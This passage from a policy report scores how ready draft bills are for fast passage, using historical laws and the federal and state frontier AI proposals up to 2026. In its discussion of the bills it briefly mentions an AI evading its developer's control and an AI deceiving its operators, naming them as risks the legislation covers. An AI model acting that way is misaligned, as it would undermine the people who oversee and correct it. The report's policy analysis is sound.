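| New enforcement cases under the new priorities | One, compared with 8 to 56 a year historically |
| Staff, January 2025 to July 2026 | Down almost 40 percent, through retirements and voluntary departures |
| Further cuts proposed in 2026 | A 67 percent reduction in the workforce |

The bureau told GAO that the changes would reduce the burden on companies and respect the legal limits on its authority. In its October report to Congress, it said it now concentrates on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). It also ended 16 orders against companies, most of which had already paid what they owed. One exception is Navy Federal Credit Union, which has refunded none of the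 $80.2 million that its canceled order required it to return to members, according to *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* in Popular Information, a newsletter critical of the cuts.

Courts have slowed the cuts. Berry (2026), in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, reported that the federal appeals court in Washington stopped the administration from dismissing nearly two thirds of the staff in June 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes a more limited result, in which the judges refused to approve the layoffs immediately and sent the plan to a lower court for review. The Act lists offices and duties that the bureau must have, and its union and other opponents of the cuts can seek to enforce those requirements. But an order to keep employees does not oblige the director to open cases.

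Vought reached the legal time limit for an acting director on August 1, 2026, and his deputy, Mark Paoletta, replaced him. The Senate Banking Committee approved Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for permanent director, 13 to 11 on September 17, according to Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson's Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On December 1, Representative Maxine Waters led a hearing on what House Financial Services Committee Democrats call the bureau's effective shutdown. A new majority can hold more hearings and refuse further funding cuts, but it cannot choose the director. In *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026), the law firm Ballard Spahr expects states and private lawyers to do more of the enforcement. It thinks the bureau could regain its former standing on January 20, 2029, when the next president takes office.

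## What makes a draft bill ready to pass quickly

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed much faster than the act that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, partly because its draft was much further along when the crisis began.

The seven readiness tests below assess how far a draft has progressed before a crisis. This reference derives them from the laws in the preceding sections and the procedures of Congress, and nobody has checked them independently.

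1. **Text.** Is there a complete bill that legislative counsel, Congress's own drafting lawyers, have checked?
2. **Committee record.** Has a committee held hearings on the bill and voted for it?
3. **Sponsors.** Do the sponsors include people in both parties and both chambers who can get it onto a schedule?
4. **Agency.** Could an existing agency run the law?
5. **Disputes.** Have the main supporters and opponents settled their differences?
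6. **Harm.** Does the bill address the harm that a likely event would reveal?
7. **Route.** Is there a procedure that could bring it to a vote in both chambers soon?

### Text, committee record and agency

A sponsor who has worked out the details of a bill before a crisis can spend the crisis looking for votes. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) lists the main questions to settle: whom the policy covers, who carries it out, what happens to people who ignore it, when it takes effect, and whether existing law must change to avoid a conflict. Single words can change the answers. For example, a definition that says a term "includes" A and B leaves room for C, but one that says the term "means" A and B does not.

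Few lawyers do this work. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025), Burke told House appropriators that his office had prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the 118th Congress, although members introduced only 10,564 bills. With 68 attorneys in that Congress's second year, the office averaged about 450 bills and more than 300 amendments per attorney. In the first 60 days of the next Congress, it received 72 percent more requests than in the same period two years earlier. *FY27 Leg Branch House Appropriations Requests*, a budget submission from the advocacy group BPC Action, describes demand as still rising. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014), the House office gives priority to bills that face an imminent markup, conference or floor vote. A member who sends in a new idea during a crisis may therefore wait behind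 bills already moving through Congress.

To reduce the backlog, Burke's office now offers a "formatting only" service, which formats a client's text as a bill without legal review. A draft can therefore look official even if no counsel has examined it, so the text test includes whether the draft had a legal review.

Hearings let opponents state their objections while there is still time to fix the text. Other members, most of whom are not specialists, can then see from the committee's vote who in each party accepts the result. Sarbanes's committee gave the rest of the Senate that information a week before WorldCom's disclosure. Congress can skip this work, as it mostly did with the USA PATRIOT Act, but may have to do it later. Congress did not add the right to challenge a section 215 order in court, an obvious subject for a hearing, until it renewed the act in 2006.

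An existing agency saves time in two ways. First, the sponsor can amend the statute the agency already enforces, and the drafting guide explains that the new material then comes under that statute's general definitions and enforcement provisions. Second, the agency can help write the bill. According to ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, agencies often give Congress technical drafting help on bills that affect them, regardless of the bill's chances or the requesting member's party. This help ranges from commenting on a draft to writing the text to a member's specifications, and it doesn't need advance clearance from the White House budget office. The FDA was able to supply the thalidomide provisions in 1962 because it already ran the law Congress was amending. The sponsor of a new agency has neither advantage and must also design the agency, as the consumer bureau's backers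 found.

### Sponsors, disputes and harm

Agenda power is control over what a committee or chamber takes up next. Committee chairs, the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader have it. Most other members don't, even prominent ones. Richard Durbin, for example, did not chair the committee that would have to consider his bill based on Warren's idea. An opponent with agenda power can stop a finished bill, as Phil Gramm did with the money-laundering proposals of 2000.

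Settling disputes usually takes longer than writing the text, unless one side gives way in advance, as happened with the tax rebates of early 2008. Swagel (2009), an economist then at the Treasury, recalls that the administration proposed the plan in early January and President Bush signed it in mid-February. He credits the speed partly to a promise that the administration would not fight for "Bush-style" tax policy. Treasury staff reported one morning that a compromise could be weeks away, but negotiators agreed on the tax provisions late that evening.

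An old dispute can also block a simple change. In autumn 2008, some economists wanted banks' creditors to exchange their debt for shares, which would have required an amendment to the bankruptcy code. Swagel considered this unrealistic because Congress had argued for years before passing a bankruptcy law in 2005, and any amendment would have revived those arguments, along with a fight over whether judges could reduce mortgage debts.

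It is hardest to judge beforehand whether a bill fits the harm, because nobody knows which event will come. A drafter can list some likely events and ask whether the bill would prevent each one, limit the damage or at least give someone legal grounds to act. In 1938 Congress added the missing safety rule to the food and drug bill, which suggests that a poor fit leads to hurried additions more than to delay.

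### Fast routes to the floor

The quickest route in the Senate is unanimous consent, which needs no recorded vote. On April 17, 2013, two days after the Boston Marathon bombing, the Senate received and agreed to a resolution condemning the attack, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2013). Such a resolution has no legal force, so senators had little reason to object. On contested bills, senators use unanimous consent to set terms such as how long to debate, which amendments to consider and how many votes each amendment needs.

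The House equivalent is suspension of the rules. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*, members debate a bill for 40 minutes, cannot amend it, and need a two-thirds vote to pass it. The Speaker decides whom to recognize, and the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House* notes that no member has a right to make the motion. The House can also use this procedure to accept a Senate amendment or a conference report. Because it requires a two-thirds vote, the procedure suits what the Congressional Research Service calls "less controversial legislation", but a shock can make a controversial bill popular enough to pass this way. The USA PATRIOT Act and Sarbanes-Oxley received far more than two thirds of the final House vote, and Dodd-Frank received far less.

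A bill that fails under suspension of the rules can still pass the House. The Speaker can schedule it again, or the Rules Committee can propose a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate and lets a simple majority pass the bill. House leaders with a reliable majority can therefore get almost any bill through the chamber within days.

The Senate has no such shortcut for a contested bill, which needs cloture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, sixteen senators must sign the motion, the Senate usually votes on it on the second day of session after it is filed, and senators can then use up to 30 more hours. Opponents can usually force this process twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself (Congressional Research Service, 2010). Even a bill with 60 firm supporters can therefore take more than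 a week. If supporters file the first motion on a Monday, the Senate votes on it on Wednesday and may not take up the bill until Thursday. If they file the second motion that day, the Senate votes on it the following Monday and may pass the bill on Tuesday.

Support from both parties can shorten the time the Senate needs to take up a bill. Since January 2013, the Senate has been able to vote on taking up a bill one session day after a cloture motion is filed, without the additional 30 hours of consideration, if both floor leaders and seven more senators from each side sign the motion. This option, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Invoking Cloture in the Senate*, gives a sponsor a practical reason to recruit members of the other party before a crisis.

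The remaining route is to attach the draft to a must-pass bill, which can take in many additions. According to Burke, the committee approved a 1,008-page defense authorization for 2025, and members filed more than 1,387 amendments. The House adopted 338 of them, nearly one in four, and passed a 1,484-page bill, although the Senate could still reject any of the amendments. The defense bill comes only once a year, however, and a crisis may not arrive at the right time.

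Emergency measures can also pass quickly when Congress adds them to a bill that is already close to passing for other reasons. On July 13, 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for emergency powers to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed mortgage companies. The powers became law 17 days later in a housing act whose main provisions Congress had been working on for months. The act also gave the companies' regulator powers that the administration had long wanted.

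### Five drafts on the day before the shock

The table scores each draft as it stood just before the event that led to its enactment.

| Test | Food and drug bill, 1937 | Kefauver's bill, 1962 | Surveillance proposals, 2001 | Sarbanes's bill, 2002 | Warren's agency, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Met | Met | Partly met | Met | Not met |
| Committee record | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Not met |
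| Sponsors | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Not met |
| Agency | Met | Met | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Disputes | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| Harm | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
| Route | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| **Days from shock to law** | **About 250** | **Just under 90** | **45** | **35** | **674** |

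The start date for 1937 is approximate, because the Elixir deaths came to light over several weeks. Several of the scores are open to argument:

- The 1937 bill gets partial credit on disputes because Congress had settled the question of seizures but not the fight over advertising.
- Kefauver's bill gets none, since he and the Kennedy administration had just fallen out over a substitute without his patent limits.
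- Sarbanes had a possible vote after the August recess, which is why his bill partly meets the route test. It would have created a new board, but under an existing agency, the SEC.
- Bad mortgages had helped to cause the crisis of 2008, so Warren's idea was relevant to it. But the immediate emergency that September was a run on the financial system, which a consumer agency could not have stopped.

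Sarbanes's bill has the best scores and passed fastest, while Warren's agency has the worst and took the longest. The proposals in between don't follow this pattern. The 1937 bill met or partly met every test, yet it took nearly three times as long as Kefauver's, which failed three, and more than five times as long as the surveillance powers, which failed two.

The most likely explanation is the size of the shock rather than anything in the drafts. The Elixir killed about a hundred people and, according to Cavers, barely aroused the public. The September 11 attacks killed almost 3,000 in one morning, and members of Congress feared that more would follow. None of the seven tests measures the size of a shock, which can matter more than all of them together.

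### The bank rescue of 2008

The fastest law came from one of the least finished drafts. In February 2008 Paulson asked his staff to work with the Federal Reserve on ways to deal with a worsening crisis, according to Brookings (2018). Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo that went through more than a dozen versions in March and April. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* describes how they and Paulson took the plan, which was meant only for emergencies, to Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke that April.

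Under the memo's four options, the government could buy banks' bad assets, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. The memo described a $500 billion fund. Treasury officials did not ask Congress for it, because the economy was still growing and they saw no chance of approval. Swagel writes that Paulson and Bernanke could make such a request only by announcing that the financial system was close to collapse, and that by then it might be too late.

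Lehman failed on September 15. Three days later Paulson and Bernanke gave congressional leaders that warning, and on September 20 the Treasury sent Congress its bill. The U.S. Treasury's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) was three pages long, with its short title still blank. It would have let the secretary buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets on whatever terms he chose, and section 8 barred courts from reviewing his decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability* (2008) records a revised draft the next day. By September 28 the text had grown to 106 pages (Dupree, *Text Of The Wall Street Bailout Bill*, 2008).

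House leaders brought up the 2008 financial rescue under a special rule as an amendment to H.R. 3997, a bill on tax relief for service members, volunteer firefighters and Peace Corps volunteers, according to the Congressional Record. Both chambers had already acted on that bill, so the rescue did not have to go through the legislative process from the beginning. The House rejected the rescue on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 fell almost 9 percent that day.

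The Senate then put the rescue into another House bill and passed it on October 1 by 74 to 25. According to ThinkAdvisor's *House Passes Rescue Plan* (2008), senators kept the provisions the House had rejected but raised federal deposit insurance to $250,000 and extended several expiring tax breaks. *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, also lists disaster relief for the Midwest. The House considered this version under a closed rule, which allows no amendments, according to the House Rules Committee Republicans' *Rules Wrap Up* (2008). The House passed it on October 3 by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it the same day, 18 days after Lehman's failure. The additions and the falling market both pushed members toward voting yes, and it is hard to say which won more of the 58 extra votes.

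As of September 14, the rescue passed only two of the seven tests, because it had an existing agency and fit the harm well. It still became law in about half the time that Sarbanes's bill took. The memo probably helped, since Treasury staff had compared the options before the panic. The three-page bill was also quick to write because it left nearly every decision to the secretary.

Swagel calls that brevity a communications mistake that foreshadowed later recriminations. It also left Congress to write the details in a week. Congress replaced the ban on court review with several layers of oversight, including a special inspector general and a congressional panel, and limited executives' pay. It also required companies that sold assets to the government to give it warrants, which are rights to buy their shares. Swagel thought the warrants would distort the auctions the Treasury was planning.

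The broad wording also allowed the Treasury to change its plan. Paulson had told Congress that he would buy bad assets, but ten days after the law passed he arranged to buy shares in the nine largest banks. Even the original three-page draft would have permitted this. Swagel denies that it was a trick, but he says that no House Republican would have voted for a bill to buy shares in banks. A more detailed bill would have given members a clearer idea of what they were approving, and it might well have failed.

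### The background-check amendment of 2013

In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at an elementary school in Newtown, Connecticut. Senators Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Patrick Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, then negotiated a compromise on background checks for gun buyers. According to The Washington Times (2013), it would have extended the checks to all gun-show and Internet sales but exempted in-person private sales. They wrote it after the shooting, so it was not shelf legislation, but by the day of the vote it met most of the tests. It had complete text, a sponsor from each party, the support of Majority Leader Harry Reid, and a guaranteed vote, and it relied on an existing federal check system.

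The Senate rejected the background check amendment on April 17, 2013, even though it won 54 votes to 46, because Senate leaders had agreed that it would need 60 (Washington Informer, 2013). Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) counts 55 supporters, including Reid, who switched to "no" so that he could call the vote again. According to ProPublica, only four Republicans voted for the amendment, and five Democrats, including Reid, voted against it.

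The amendment failed the disputes test because 41 of the 45 Republican senators still opposed it after Manchin and Toomey had agreed with each other. Better drafting could not have made up for that. The amendment also fit the harm poorly, because the Newtown gunman had used weapons that his mother bought legally, and background checks at gun shows would not have stopped him.

The other votes that day make it harder to blame the text. The Senate voted on seven gun amendments, each needing 60 votes, and all seven failed, although five won a majority. A measure against gun trafficking came closest, with 58 votes. A proposal to make states honor each other's concealed-weapon permits got 57, three more than the background-check proposal. The shooting had brought gun policy to the floor, but it had not created enough support to pass either side's proposals.

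### Which tests predict speed and which predict content

Quick passage is most consistently associated with using an existing agency. Five of the six enacted measures relied at least partly on one, and all five became law within about 250 days. The sixth, Warren's agency, did not, and it took almost two years. A complete draft seems to matter mainly when the law must settle many details. The Treasury didn't need one in 2008 because it asked for a single broad power and left the rest for later. Sponsors and procedure also affect speed, but after a large enough shock a bill can gain sponsors and a fast procedure within days, as happened in 2001 and 2008.

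The tests for disputes, harm and committee record are better guides to what a law will contain. Congress tends to drop or weaken the parts still in dispute, such as Kefauver's patent limits and the "plain vanilla" products of 2009. It adds text where the draft does not address the harm, as it did with the safety review of new drugs in 1938. Provisions that have gone through committee seem more likely to survive. Most of Sarbanes's June text is in the final Act, though the committee's rule on loans is not.

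These conclusions are tentative, and the evidence for the agency test is weaker than it looks. If each of the seven tests were matched at random to one of the five scored bills, the chance that at least one test would be matched to the slowest bill would be 1 − (4/5)^7, or 79 percent. So a match between one test and one slow law could easily be a coincidence.

The scoring has other weaknesses. The tests come partly from the five cases that the table scores, and the scores reflect hindsight. All five drafts led to laws, so the table shares the bias toward enacted bills that limits most research on the subject, and the Manchin-Toomey amendment is only one counterexample. The tests overlap, since a bill with powerful sponsors is more likely to get hearings, legal review and a place on the floor.

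A fairer test would score a large group of bills before any crisis, then track what happened to all of them, including those Congress ignored. The frontier AI bills introduced since 2023 make this test possible because their outcomes are still unknown.

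## Federal frontier AI bills from 2023 to May 2026

The first federal proposals on frontier AI followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and a series of expert warnings. In 2023 OpenAI openly supported licensing the most powerful models, according to the CSIS think-tank study *Toward a Federal Framework*. No disaster was forcing Congress to hurry, so sponsors had time to draft, hold hearings and bargain. By the end of May 2026 only one of the main proposals had cleared a committee, and none had reached the floor of either chamber.

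### A licensing plan and a roadmap

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the chair and senior Republican of a Judiciary subcommittee on technology, published a framework for AI legislation. Under the framework, a new independent body would license and audit developers. According to *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, people harmed by AI could sue, and AI companies would not be protected by Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

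The framework was a list of principles that did not specify how large a model had to be before its developer needed a license, how the government would fund the new body, or what the penalties for violations would be. Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). He and Hawley did not introduce a bill on testing advanced models until September 2025, and that bill only calls for the Energy Department to make recommendations on licensing. The framework fully met none of the seven readiness tests. It was about as developed as Warren's proposed consumer agency had been in 2007, although two senators already supported it.

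Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer of New York ran a separate effort. In autumn 2023 he invited executives, researchers and advocates to nine forums on AI, most of them closed to the press. On May 15, 2024, his working group published a roadmap based on what it had heard, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024). The roadmap left committees to draft the bills. A month later the institute, which campaigns for AI safety, was still suggesting frameworks that could form the basis of bills.

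The forums used up eight months in which Schumer, the senator with the most control over the schedule, wanted to act but had no bill to bring forward. By July 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) was warning that the party conventions and the election had shortened the calendar and made major legislation harder to pass.

### The Thune-Klobuchar bill

Senators John Thune of South Dakota and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023) on November 15, 2023, with four other members of the Commerce Committee, two from each party. The bill regulates AI by its use and has no training-compute threshold. As introduced, its strictest rules covered "critical-impact" systems, which put rights or safety at significant risk when they make important decisions in criminal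 justice, run critical infrastructure or identify people from biometric data without their consent.

Under the committee's version, an organization using a critical-impact system would first have to assess the risks and send the Commerce Department a report. Once the department had issued testing standards, the organization would also have to certify that its system met them. Developers would have to tell these organizations about a model's training data, known risks and limits. The department could fine violators up to the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the product. It could not keep a system off the market because of what a risk report revealed, but it could ban an organization that intentionally broke the law from deploying critical-impact systems.

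The bill would have taken effect slowly. It gave the department up to a year to write a certification plan, barred it from issuing standards before submitting the plan, and normally required a wait of at least 180 days before a standard took effect.

The committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, but did not formally report it to the Senate until December 18, and then without a written report, according to Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023*. That left 16 days, including the holidays, before the Congress ended and the bill died. By then it could realistically pass only by unanimous consent or as part of a larger bill.

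It still scores better than any other proposal from these years. It had complete text, a committee vote and sponsors from both parties, and it relied on an existing agency. Its weakest point is its fit with the harm. A general-purpose model that helped someone design a pathogen would have fallen outside the strictest rules in the bill as introduced, unless somebody also used the model for one of the listed purposes.

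Thune, the bill's author, became majority leader in January 2025, which gave him control of the Senate schedule. In September 2026 he was still working with Klobuchar on an unreleased successor to the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### Romney's review office

In April 2024, Mitt Romney of Utah and three other senators proposed a narrower framework that dealt only with the risk that frontier models could help someone create biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber threats. The senators left open whether an existing agency, a new one or a coordinating body should run the system, and asked for public comments by May 17, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The framework built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had focused on the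 same threats and required developers to report on their most advanced models.

The senators turned the framework into a bill in eight months. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under an official confirmed by the Senate. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The review had four steps:

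1. The office designs a test that measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.
2. The developer runs the test before release and sends in the results. FedScoop, a trade publication, described this as a take-home test.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
4. If the office finds that the developer has not sufficiently reduced the risk to national security, it may prohibit the release. The developer can ask for another review or appeal to the secretary of commerce.

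Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill also required developers to protect their models from theft and required cloud companies and chip sellers to check the identity of foreign customers. It authorized $50 million for the office.

This bill was much more complete than Durbin's five-page bill of 2008, but nobody had tested it in a hearing. For example, it did not expressly require developers to wait for a review's result before releasing a model. The department could probably have closed this gap by regulation, since the bill let it set timelines. The bill also gave the office a year to design the test and write its rules, whereas the new-drug rule of 1938 took effect at once. Even if Congress had passed the bill within days of a disaster, a year could have gone by without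 a review.

The bill also forbids the office to require tests for risks beyond those listed, so a model that evaded its developer's control would raise no issue unless it also posed a listed risk. The power to prohibit applies only when a developer gives outsiders access, so it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

The sponsors introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, fifteen days before that Congress ended and Romney retired. The Center for AI Policy called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. The bill's other four sponsors stayed in the Senate, but Romney had led the effort, and Gelman's research suggests that ideas often vanish when their sponsors leave.

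### A model bill from outside Congress

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, had already published a more ambitious text, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It proposed a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, along with civil and criminal penalties, wider liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. The group said it hoped congressional offices would use part or all of the text.

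*RTFB*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the bill section by section. The bill sorts AI systems into four levels of concern. Systems trained with less than 10^24 operations, one hundredth of Romney's threshold, start at the lowest level and face no restrictions. Developers of second-level systems must register their training plans and test the system every month. If it scores 80 percent on any of the specified benchmarks, they must stop training and report it.

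Developers at the two highest levels need separate permits to assemble the hardware, train the system, hold the finished model and release it, and a substantial change requires a new application. A two-page fast-track form covers specialized tools for uses such as weather forecasting and fraud detection.

Mowshowitz was sympathetic to the aims but worried about the discretion this gave the agency. Officials would score each application on factors including the applicant's reputation, but the bill leaves the standard for approval mostly unspecified. A company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it approved, and officials could favor firms they liked. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get government permission before speaking. Mowshowitz thought such warnings came too often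 to be informative but agreed they often pointed to real problems.

The emergency powers would let the agency respond to an imminent AI threat. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the group, wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them, disputing a critic's claim that they would last six months. There is a good case for drafting such limits early, since Congress had to negotiate them in a hurry in 2001 and 2008.

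The draft had no congressional sponsor when the group released it, according to a Politico Pro article quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). By July the group had turned to proposals more likely to win consensus, on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers. In April 2025 it published a narrower version. The new text exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training and required an independent audit before the agency could issue a permit, according to Center for AI Policy (2025). It kept the new agency and the emergency powers, neither of which appears in the 2024 and 2025 Senate bills on testing advanced models.

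### The testing bill of 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on September 29, 2025, with a bill that postpones most of these design problems. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model itself. A developer that refuses may not release the model and must pay at least $1 million per day of violation, with no upper limit.

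The bill requires developers to participate but sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperates may release its model whatever the tests find. The department must use the results to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days. It must also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, which roughly means AI that outperforms people at most tasks and could escape their control. These options may include nationalization. The program expires after seven years.

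The blog post *Review* (2025), from Chemical Facility Security News, noted that the bill provides no new money. It called the reporting duty and its penalty a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. That may be right, but Congress would have to pass another law before the department could reject a model for failing its tests.

The list of risks is broader than Romney's and includes loss of control and attempts by an AI system to deceive its operators. Some of the wording is too broad. For example, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover an ordinary software fault. The definition does little harm in a bill about testing, but it could do a lot if a later drafter copied it into a bill that required companies to report incidents or stop using a model.

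Under both Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and Romney's, an outdated compute threshold would stay in force until Congress changed it. Romney's bill has the secretary of commerce recommend changes every two years. Hawley and Blumenthal's has the secretary of energy propose a new definition, which takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it.

The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which neither sponsor chaired, and nothing further happened to it, according to a June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. In March 2026, a long draft AI bill from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included a title whose section headings match those of the testing bill. She was apparently reusing the testing bill as one part of a larger package.

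### Liability and whistleblowers

Two other 2025 bills would rely on injured people and employees to enforce the law. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Richard Durbin in September, would classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by them could bring product liability claims, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). The bill had a more direct trigger than the frontier bills. That month, parents told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots had contributed to their teenage children's suicides.

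The liability bill relies on courts, which already hear product cases, so it needs no new agency. It also does not need to define a frontier model. Its weakness is that lawsuits usually come after the harm. The prospect of damages may make developers more careful, but no court could order a dangerous model withdrawn until someone had a case to bring.

Senator Charles Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees of AI companies from being fired or otherwise punished for reporting dangers. It followed reports in 2024 that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Employees could complain to the Labor Department, which already handles similar complaints from other industries. Because of this, and because Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, the bill did better than most on the agency and sponsor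 tests. It would help the public learn about a danger but give officials no new power to deal with it. Neither bill had become law by the end of May 2026.

### How the main proposals score

The table scores the five broader proposals at the furthest point each had reached by the end of May 2026.

| Test | Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Thune-Klobuchar bill, 2024 | Romney's bill, 2024 | Center for AI Policy's model bill, 2024 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 |
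|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Not met | Met | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Committee record | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Sponsors | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Agency | Not met | Met | Partly met | Not met | Met |
| Disputes | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Harm | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
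| Route | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Some of these scores are judgment calls. The Thune-Klobuchar bill gets only partial credit for its committee record because the committee published no explanation of the text for later drafters to use. Romney's proposed office would have been new but inside an existing department, much like the auditing board under the SEC. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill gets partial credit on harm because it would detect more kinds of danger than Romney's but could not stop a release over them.

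By late 2025 Congress had usable text for a testing program, but no proposal had a way to reach the floor. The bill that best fit a wide range of disasters had no sponsor, and the bill with the best committee record contained little specifically about the most capable models. A large shock could still bring a bill to the floor. The unsettled disputes are a harder obstacle, and the largest was over a subject that neither Romney's bill nor Hawley and Blumenthal's covers.

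### The change of administration and the fight over state laws

Donald Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI when he took office in January 2025, as he had promised during his campaign. The repeal removed the reporting duties that Romney's framework had built on. Trump was also likely to veto any bill resembling Biden's policy. By then, according to CSIS, the federal government was worried about overregulation and was actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

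Neither Romney's bill nor Hawley and Blumenthal's contains a preemption clause, so courts would have had to resolve any conflicts with state laws. The omission was understandable in 2024, but by the summer of 2025 companies and the White House wanted a federal law mainly to replace state ones.

Their first attempt was a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. The House included it in the 2025 budget reconciliation bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because even the ban's main Senate supporter, Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, the ban lacked majority support. The same bill cut the consumer bureau's funding cap, so reconciliation could pass a contested measure that had a majority.

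A trade might have looked like the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute that AI policy writer Dean Ball wrote outside Congress. It combined federal transparency rules for frontier developers with a three-year "national learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of precautionary state rules. Such a deal would have given each side something, whereas the ten-year ban had offered supporters of regulation nothing.

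The administration then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On March 20, 2026, the White House released a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

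Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order partly reflects this limit, since it relies on lawsuits and threats to withhold money. Only Congress or a court could eliminate those laws, so the order increased pressure for a federal statute. It also gave Democrats a reason to distrust any bill that limited the states.

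Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), described the resulting deadlock in October 2026. He expected a Democratic House to reject broad preemption of state laws and Trump to reject any bill that left those laws in place. Joel Thayer, who heads a technology policy group, said the fight over the ban had made even narrow proposals suspect, because opponents called them gifts to the industry before anyone had examined their wording. Evan Swarztrauber, a former FCC adviser, thought Congress might still accept preemption limited to safety testing, which is close to the bargain the later FRONTIER Act proposed.

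## State frontier AI laws as models for a federal statute

While Congress argued over whether to override state AI laws, California (September 2025), New York (December 2025) and Illinois (July 2026) enacted very similar frontier AI safety laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share a "core regulatory template" of definitions, thresholds and duties.

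Members of Congress could use the template as shelf legislation even though they did not write it. It has some advantages over a bill that has only sat in committee. A state legislature has already amended the text until a majority would vote for it and a governor would sign it. Companies that must comply can measure the cost instead of predicting it, and after some years of enforcement, officials can show what the law achieved. Warren's proposed consumer agency had no comparable record in 2008. The state AI laws were heavily amended, but only California's is in force, and it has applied for less than a year.

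### California's second attempt

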